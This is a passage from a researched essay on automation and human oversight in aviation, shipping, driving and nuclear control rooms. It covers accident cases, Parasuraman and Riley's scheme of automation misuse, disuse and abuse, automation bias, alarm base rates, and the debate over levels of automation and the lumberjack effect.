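The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have had an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

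In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet and passed the speed of sound while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and landed safely. By 2019, the system's developers credited it with saving at least seven pilots. Such cases are stronger evidence than most claims of prevented accidents, because the flight recorder shows the aircraft heading for the ground and the pilot not responding. In some of them, the pilot might still have recovered unaided.

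The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system was designed first to do no harm, then to stay out of the way of a pilot deliberately flying close to the ground, and only then to prevent a crash. It therefore waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have acted, and the pilot can still override it. Because it acts late and briefly, a false activation usually interrupts the pilot for only a few seconds, whereas MCAS acted early and repeatedly, using data from one sensor.

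### The crash in Katy, Texas

Letting a person override automation can also be fatal. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car was driving itself.

*Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that data from the car showed the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit. The data support Tesla's earlier statement that the driver had overridden the system. The Associated Press drew the same conclusion in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

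The finding is preliminary and does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver's account and the data also conflict less than they seem to, because a driver can still control the speed with the accelerator while the system is on. The NTSB said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

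A car that withheld full power on a residential street might have prevented this crash, but it might also trap a driver who needed to accelerate out of the path of a lorry. Regulators have started with a case where that conflict rarely arises. UN Regulation No. 175, which took effect in 2025, covers systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. The tests use a stationary car with an obstacle just ahead, where a driver almost never has a good reason to accelerate hard. A system that met only this standard might not have intervened in the Katy crash.

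### Firm and yielding limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far a computer should restrict a pilot. Since the A320, Airbus has built its airliners with limits that the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

| | Airbus A320 and later models | Boeing 777 and 787 |
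|---|---|---|
| Bank | Stops at 67 degrees | Controls resist beyond 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further |
| Angle of attack | Stops short of a stall, however hard the pilot pulls | Pulling gets heavier, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Force from pulling up | Stops at 2.5 g | No fixed limit |

Firm limits let a frightened pilot pull back as hard as possible without having to judge where a stall begins. US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, and the captain held the A320's nose high as he ditched in the Hudson River. The NTSB credited the limits with letting him do this without risking a stall. All 155 people aboard survived. In the final moments, the software also kept the nose slightly lower than he commanded, which may have made the impact harder.

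In February 2009, near Buffalo, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the control column when the stall warning activated. His aircraft, a Bombardier Q400, had a device that pushes the column forward in a stall, but a pilot can overpower it. The device pushed three times, and he pulled against it each time. The aircraft crashed, killing fifty people. A limit that acted before the stall and that the captain could not override would probably have saved them.

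Boeing's approach works better when the designers have not foreseen the emergency or the computer has the wrong data. The China Airlines 747 that fell out of control in 1985 reached about 5 g as its captain pulled out of the dive. The pullout damaged the aircraft, but it landed. An Airbus would have limited him to 2.5 g, and nobody knows whether he could have recovered within that limit. But Airbus's 67-degree bank limit might have prevented the dive.

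False data is a more serious problem for firm limits, as Qantas 72 showed. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the one correct reading and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the sidestick back. After talking to technicians on the ground, the crew switched off an air data unit, which removed the protection and restored normal control. Unlike the Lion Air crew, they had enough height to look for an override they did not already know.

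### What the accident records can show

The best-known accidents are weak evidence on whether Airbus's firm limits are better than Boeing's yielding ones, which the pilot can override. The A300 that crashed at Nagoya had no firm limits of this kind. The 737 MAX has none of the 777's yielding limits, and MCAS went against Boeing's stated preference for leaving the pilot in charge. On Air France 447, the firm stall protection had stopped working before the aircraft stalled.

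Airbus's yearly accident statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control among airliners whose computers limit the pilot's inputs than among the previous generation. But Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 in the safer group, so the figures support having limits but don't show which kind is better. Newer aircraft also have better terrain warnings and engines, and airlines in richer countries tend to fly more of them, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

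Crashes are now so rare that directly comparing the crash rates of two designs would require a very large number of flights. Suppose one design had a fatal loss of control once in 10 million flights and the other once in 20 million. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 460 million flights of each design, with about 46 crashes of the first and 23 of the second. The 777 and 787 together have made only tens of millions of flights.

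In a simulator experiment, researchers could give the same pilots both kinds of limit in the same emergencies, with correct sensor data in some and false data in others, and count how often they recovered. Which kind of limit is safer in service would still depend on how often sensors fail compared with how often pilots pull too hard. Airlines' routine flight recordings could help to estimate both.

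## Misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

Designers set a machine's limits, but operators usually decide when to switch the automation on, how often to check it and whether to believe its alarms. Researchers call relying on it too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse. The terms come from a 1997 review by Raja Parasuraman, who had led the 1993 complacency experiment, and Victor Riley of the avionics maker Honeywell. The review added a third error, abuse, which designers and managers make.

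### Parasuraman and Riley's scheme

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley described the three errors and the conditions that encourage each:

| | What happens | What encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | An operator relies on automation too much, and fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions | Heavy workload, reliable and consistent automation, status indicators that are easy to overlook |
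| Disuse | An operator neglects automation that would have helped | Alarms that often go off falsely |
| Abuse | Designers automate a task, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it affects people's performance | Choosing what to automate by what is technically possible or cheap |

Trust, workload and risk all influence whether operators use automation. Operators tend to use it when they trust it more than they trust their own skill. The effect of workload is less clear. Operators say they switch automation on when they are busy, but experiments that made the work harder often found no change in how much people used it. Deciding whether to use an aid also takes effort, which a busy person may not want to make. People differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley thought it difficult to predict what any one operator would do.

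Parasuraman and Riley (1997) argued that abuse can cause misuse and disuse. If designers automate everything they can, the operator mostly has to monitor, and people who only monitor tend to rely on the machine too much. Operators also learn to ignore an alarm that designers have set to go off at the slightest sign of danger.

Managers can also leave operators no choice about using automation. In January 1996, a Washington Metro train running under automatic control in a snowstorm overran its last station and hit a parked train, killing the operator. Managers had banned manual driving even in bad weather, and controllers had refused the operator's request to drive by hand. His employer required him to rely on the automation, so it would make little sense to call this misuse.

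### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid did not report a problem. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

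Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. All the students had instruments that showed the aircraft's true state. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that the aid would have missed, while those with it responded to only 59 per cent. Students followed the aid's advice 65 per cent of the time when the instruments contradicted it.

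These rates cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they do not show whether people are better off without one. People with an aid miss 41 per cent of the events it does not report, against 3 per cent for people working alone. If they never missed an event the aid reported, they would miss fewer events overall as long as the aid overlooked less than about 7 per cent of all events, since 0.07 × 41 is roughly 3.

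Professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures that triggered no alert. Every pilot who received a false engine fire message shut down the engine, although its other readings were normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

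The false memories are more worrying than the shutdowns, because a pilot who remembers evidence that never existed will not learn from the mistake. Shutting down an engine on a doubtful warning might be sensible, since an airliner can fly safely on its remaining engine but a real fire could destroy the aircraft.

Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), teams of two made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and bias in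 human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency in experts as well as beginners, which simple practice did not eliminate.

People do not always defer to machines. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students saw photographs of terrain for about three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a soldier was hidden there. In one experiment, students saw a computer's answer before giving their own. They were wrong on 27 per cent of the slides where the computer was wrong, and on 13 per cent of those where it was right. They leaned towards the computer's answer whether it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

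In other experiments, students saw the computer's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the computer's. Even among those told that the computer was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people misuse an aid when they see its answer first, and disuse it when they see it afterwards. The evidence is indirect, because one experiment measured mistakes on individual slides and the others measured a single choice at the end. But it suggests that one person can both misuse and disuse the same machine.

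### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Automation bias contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, in June 1995. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose GPS antenna cable. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard, and an autopilot steered it along a programmed route using its GPS position. The cable began to separate about 52 minutes after departure.

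The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

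As a safeguard, the autopilot continually made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now making the same calculation from the same speed and heading data, so the two positions agreed. Meanwhile, the wind and current carried the ship west by about half a nautical mile every hour.

The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They did, but took the position from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the autopilot's map. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have revealed the error. Two officers said they had compared the systems during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

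On the evening of 10 June, the officers had several more chances to notice:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:45 | The chief officer sees a radar target where he expects the first buoy of the Boston shipping lane. It is probably a buoy marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lane. Glare from the setting sun prevents him from identifying it by eye. |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights, which are on Nantucket. The second officer takes no action. |
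| 21:45 | The captain asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy. He says that he has, but he has not. |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer again takes no action. |
| 22:20 | The ship veers sharply, and the second officer switches to manual steering. |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground, 17 miles from where the officers think it is. |

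Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". They had some reason to trust the display, because the navigation system had worked well for more than three years. Earlier GPS failures had usually set off the loud alarm, so the officers had learned to wait for it and stopped looking for the small letters.

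Moray's argument that sensible operators check reliable equipment less often is a weak defence here, because the officers could have compared the two position displays in seconds and were approaching some of the most dangerous shoals on the American coast. Automation bias only partly explains the second officer's conduct. He said he had reported the buoy because the GPS showed the ship on course, but he also deceived a captain who was trying to check. The NTSB blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the navigation system as well as the officers.

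The ship also had an alarm that normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but somebody had set it to zero. Officers usually did this in port, where the alarm would otherwise have sounded continuously. At its usual setting, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

### Why operators ignore alarms

An alarm can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose it checks for a dangerous event that is present in a fraction p of checks. It sounds in a fraction h of the checks where the event is present, the hit rate, and in a fraction f of those where it is absent, the false alarm rate. True alarms then make up p × h of all checks, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × f. The share of alarms that are true is

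p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an alarm has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the event it detects is present in one check in 1,000. In 100,000 checks, the event is present 100 times and the alarm catches 99 of them. The alarm also sounds falsely in 999 of the other 99,900 checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are true.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
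|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The alarm catches every event | 9% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 50% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but the hit rate falls to 80% | 44% |
| The event becomes ten times rarer | 1% |

Catching the last few events hardly changes what operators experience. Reducing false alarms helps them much more, but with the same sensors it usually means making the alarm less sensitive. In the fourth row, the alarm misses 20 of every 100 events, compared with one originally. The last row shows that if safety engineers make the danger rarer and leave the alarm unchanged, a larger share of its warnings will be false.

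Moray's reasoning about losses also applies to alarms. When 9 per cent of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile if it can prevent a loss more than about 11 times as large as the loss from responding. A pilot should therefore climb when a ground warning sounds, even if most warnings are false. People often respond less than this reasoning justifies, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment that reduced the effect by telling people how trustworthy an alarm was. Parasuraman and Riley also favoured graded alarms, which show how likely the danger is.

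False alarms contributed to the crash of Korean Air Flight 801 on 6 August 1997. The Boeing 747 hit a hill on its approach to Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a system on Guam that warned controllers when an aircraft was flying too low, but it had produced so many false alarms that the FAA had disabled it within 54 nautical miles of its radar. The National Transportation Safety Board calculated that the system would have warned the controller about 64 seconds before the impact if it had not been disabled.

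The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain's handling of the approach, and the controller might not have passed on a warning in time. Even so, the FAA had other ways to reduce false alarms, such as adjusting the system to the local terrain. The case is also hard to classify under the 1997 scheme. The FAA's decision not to use a helpful system was disuse, but the controller on duty had no part in it, so from the controller's position it looks more like abuse.

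### The Uber crash in Tempe

Worries about false alarms also influenced the design of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and one operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

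| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system changes its classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision. It holds back from braking and gives no alert. |
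| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed its classification, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

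Uber chose to have its system wait one second when only hard braking could avoid a collision. The delay gave the system time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to act, but the system did not alert the operator to the delay. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for dangers that did not exist. If, after that second, the hardest braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, it did not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

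The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency so both systems could run together.

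Uber had also removed the second operator, who until the autumn of 2017 sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. It gave that work to the driver, with a simpler tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. The NTSB found that this gave the driver more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

These decisions fit Parasuraman and Riley's definition of abuse, because Uber made the operator the main safeguard while making that job harder. The crash also gives some support to their claim that abuse leads to misuse. A second operator would have made it harder to watch a phone unnoticed, although Skitka's teams of two made as many errors as people working alone. Nobody compared cars with one operator to cars with two, so the effect of the change to one operator is unknown.

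### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators often take the blame for failures in systems they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the damage to the operator's reputation protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the misleading equipment.

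The legal outcome in Tempe was similar. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

However, the operator could have prevented the crash. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, against company rules, and she spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put it. Her lawyers later said she had been listening to the show and reading work messages on another phone, which would also have taken her eyes off the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time. In its statement of probable cause, it listed the operator's inattention first and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors.

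She also had much more control than the captain of Qantas Flight 72, whose aircraft briefly did not respond to his sidestick. Her brake pedal and steering wheel worked, and using either would have disengaged the automation immediately. Elish's argument is therefore weak as a claim that the operator could do nothing, but stronger as a point about how blame is shared, because the operator's fault does not reduce Uber's.

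Uber also had reason to expect such behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked its recordings of them. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but it also needed a way to notice inattention during a drive. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

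### Trust that matches reliability

If people misuse automation because they trust it too much and disuse it because they trust it too little, the remedy is to match their trust to what the automation can do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how to do this. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, which may not match their trust. For instance, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

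Lee and See describe three ways of judging whether trust is appropriate:

- **Calibration** is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capability. Trusting it too much can lead to misuse, and trusting it too little can lead to disuse.
- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when capability does. The students who leaned towards the computer's answer whether it was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time had poor resolution.
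- **Specificity** is whether a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a system, or between one moment and another.

The high trust that the Royal Majesty's officers had in the GPS lacked specificity. It was fair given the GPS's record over three years but badly wrong for the 34 hours after the cable failed. A driver using BlueCruise could make a similar mistake by trusting it as much when approaching a stationary car at 70 mph as in moving traffic. Displaying the system's confidence from moment to moment, as in the aircraft icing experiment, might solve both problems, but an overall reliability figure would not.

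Changing how much people trust automation may not be enough to change how they use it. John Lee and Neville Moray ran an experiment in which people operated a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each part of the plant by hand or automatically, and one part failed from time to time. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rarely changed how they ran a part during a session, even after it failed. Habit or the effort of switching may explain this as well as trust does.

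### Whether the labels depend on hindsight

Investigators usually apply the label "misuse", like "loss of situation awareness", after an accident. If the Royal Majesty's antenna cable had stayed connected, its officers would have plotted GPS positions in the same way and reached Boston on time, and nobody would have examined how they navigated. These labels are fair only if someone could have applied them before the outcome was known.

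Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when a rational person would do better to ignore it, but they measured it by counting how often people were wrong when the aid was wrong. This measure can make good judgement look like misuse. Suppose an aid is right on 90 slides in 100 and a person working alone is right on 80. Someone who always follows the aid makes 10 mistakes, half as many as they would make alone. But they are wrong every time the aid is wrong, so they get the highest possible misuse score.

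A fairer test is whether the operator's way of working was reasonable given what they could have known beforehand. The Royal Majesty's officers fail this test because good seamanship already required them to check a position against more than one source. The Tempe operator also fails it, because her employer had banned phones at the wheel. The result is less clear for the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message, because shutting down the engine whenever that message appears may be the right policy, even if it is sometimes a mistake.

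The same test should apply to abuse, because managers' decisions also look worse after an accident. Uber's decision to use one operator might have seemed efficient if nobody had died. But Uber already trained operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and its software had no way to anticipate them. Uber therefore knew before the crash that it was relying on the operator to handle that danger.

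## How much to automate, and what to do when nobody can take over

Uber's engineers automated the driving in Tempe and left the operator to catch whatever the software missed. Designers can divide the work in many other ways, and for almost fifty years researchers have looked for one that brings the benefits of automation while keeping the operator able to take over. They still disagree about whether the patterns they found in laboratories hold in real control rooms.

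### Levels and stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, the person does everything. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action and carries it out either if the person approves or unless the person objects in time. At the highest, the computer decides and acts without consulting anybody.

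This scale mostly describes who makes a decision, but machines also help with the work before and after it. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided tasks into four stages:

| Stage | What a machine might do for an air traffic controller |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Highlight aircraft flying near each other |
| Analysing it | Predict which of them will come too close |
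| Deciding | Recommend turning one of them |
| Acting | Send the instruction to the aircraft |

*What to Automate* (2013) calls the stage the "type" of automation and uses "level" for how much control the machine has within it. Each stage can have its own level, so a system might predict conflicts entirely by itself and leave the controller to resolve them. Researchers combine type and level into the degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. This combined measure can't rank every pair of systems, such as one that does all of the analysis and one that does a little of the analysis and a little of the deciding.

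Practitioners have had mixed success with numbered levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written such levels into their cockpit policies. Several airlines dropped the levels because pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on and off separately, and the combinations can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The SAE levels for cars leave out automatic emergency braking, although it applies the brakes.

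### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Mica Endsley and David Kaber built a scale of their own and tested all of it. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had given a more detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment two years earlier. Person and computer shared the monitoring at every level except the first and last, so the levels differ mainly in the other three functions:

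| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
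| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students performed a simulated control task in which coloured boxes of different sizes drifted towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were always more boxes than the students could eliminate, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked questions to test situation awareness.

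While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. Performance was worse when students and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. Students overlooked the fewest boxes at levels 7 and 8, and the most when working entirely by hand.

After a failure, students were slowest to regain control at levels 3 and 8, and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. At both levels they could line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought that this had drawn the students' attention to future boxes and away from what was happening when the computer stopped. Batch processing was among the worst arrangements after a failure, although it had been among the best in normal running. Action support did about as well in normal running without the same difficulty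 in recovery, apparently because the student still took part in every action.

The awareness results were close to the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found in 1995. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer selected the options or shared in selecting them. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to students having more time to watch the task when they did not have to choose. But at level 8, students understood the task well and still recovered poorly, so good understanding did not guarantee a quick return to manual work.

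Kaber and Endsley's results suggest that keeping the person involved in carrying out each action helped recovery. This is a narrower conclusion than their recommendation of intermediate levels of automation, because levels 3 and 8 are also intermediate. The evidence for any single level is also thin. Thirty students did four trials each, so the 120 trials averaged 12 per level, and only half of them included failures.

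### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, counting only statistically significant differences, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with each step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with each step.

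| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The researchers called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without the drawbacks. The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people's understanding of the situation up to date, and advised designers concerned about recovery to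 leave operators some part in deciding and acting.

This advice has become influential, but the figure behind it rests on few experiments. Six experiments compared automation on both sides of the line between analysis and action, and only two of them measured how people performed after the automation failed. Both came from one Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's four authors. The method can also miss difficulties that do not grow steadily from one level of automation to the next. In the 1999 experiment, students had difficulties at levels 3 and 8, but the correlation for recovery was almost exactly zero.

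An experiment with pilots gives the advice some indirect support. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in a simulated attack. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, where the computer did everything. They may have been more engaged, but faster responses on a monitoring task don't show that they would recover better from a failure.

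More automation can be better overall even if it makes failures much worse, provided failures are rare enough. For example, a moderately automated system might lose 10 units in each ordinary operation and 1,000 when the automation fails. A more automated version might lose only 8 units in an ordinary operation but 3,000 in a failure, because its operator recovers less well. The second version loses 2 fewer units in each ordinary operation and 2,000 more in each failure, so it is better if the automation fails in fewer than about one operation in 1,000. A designer therefore needs to know the failure rate as well as how well operators recover, and for a new system the failure rate is usually a guess.

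### The test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic plant simulators, doubted that any of this applied to control rooms. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. One of those four tested military personnel on work outside their expertise. They found little sign of the trade-off in these four studies.

Their argument is good on the first point and weaker on the second. Only one of the four studies, an experiment with air traffic controllers by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, measured recovery from a failure, so the other three are not evidence against a loss in recovery. The 20 controllers in that experiment tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, but the difference was not significant.

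Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, both by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well the crews handled the failure or on their workload, and their measured situation awareness rose as automation increased.

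Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. An aid that still works could easily help a crew to deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
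- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and the paper gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the study could not compare it with performance after a failure.

The objection about the valve matters most. The meta-analysis examined people who had to do a job by hand after the automation failed, whereas the nuclear crews' automation kept working. But a stuck relief valve is a realistic problem, since one let much of the coolant escape at Three Mile Island. Designers need to know how automation affects an operator's response to a faulty plant as well as to faulty automation, and the effects may differ.

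With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual changes, which would be a very large effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They saw no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. But a null result from eight crews can show only that the effect is probably not enormous.

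Several other differences could explain why the nuclear crews coped. They had years of training, worked in teams, and followed a checklist with no unrelated task to do at the same time. After the first scenario, they also had reason to expect another fault. The students in most of the earlier experiments had at most a few hours' practice and often had to do two or three tasks at once.

Another possibility is that the procedure system's displays kept the crews well informed, but evidence from the same researchers makes this less likely. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that displays showing what the automation was doing helped operators when it controlled individual components. They did not find this benefit in an experiment with automation that carried out procedures.

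The trade-off is reasonably well established for people with little experience who lose an aid they were relying on, but its size among professionals is unknown. A fair test, which nobody has yet run, would vary the degree of automation in a procedure system used by licensed crews and have the system itself go wrong once, without warning.

### Giving control back at intervals

The trade-off assumes a fixed division of work. *What to Automate* attributes many of automation's unwanted effects to designers usually choosing its type and level once and for all. Adaptive automation instead changes the division while the system runs. A simple version occasionally hands a task back to the operator, much as Bainbridge had proposed for each shift.

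In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether a short period of manual work improves people's monitoring of automation. They used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment, in which a computer watched the gauges. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at catching the computer's misses. One group then took over the gauges for ten minutes before the computer resumed. In a second group, only the people who had been monitoring badly did so. A comparison group kept the automation throughout. For the rest of the experiment, the first two groups caught significantly more of the computer's misses.

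This is a useful result from a small intervention, but engagement may not be the reason for it. In these simulations, the gauges go wrong every minute or so. People who watch them unaided for ten minutes see one fault after another and learn to expect more, and people detect signals better when they expect them. An operator who takes manual control of a healthy power station for ten minutes will probably see no faults. The experiment also followed people for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it cannot show how often they would need another.

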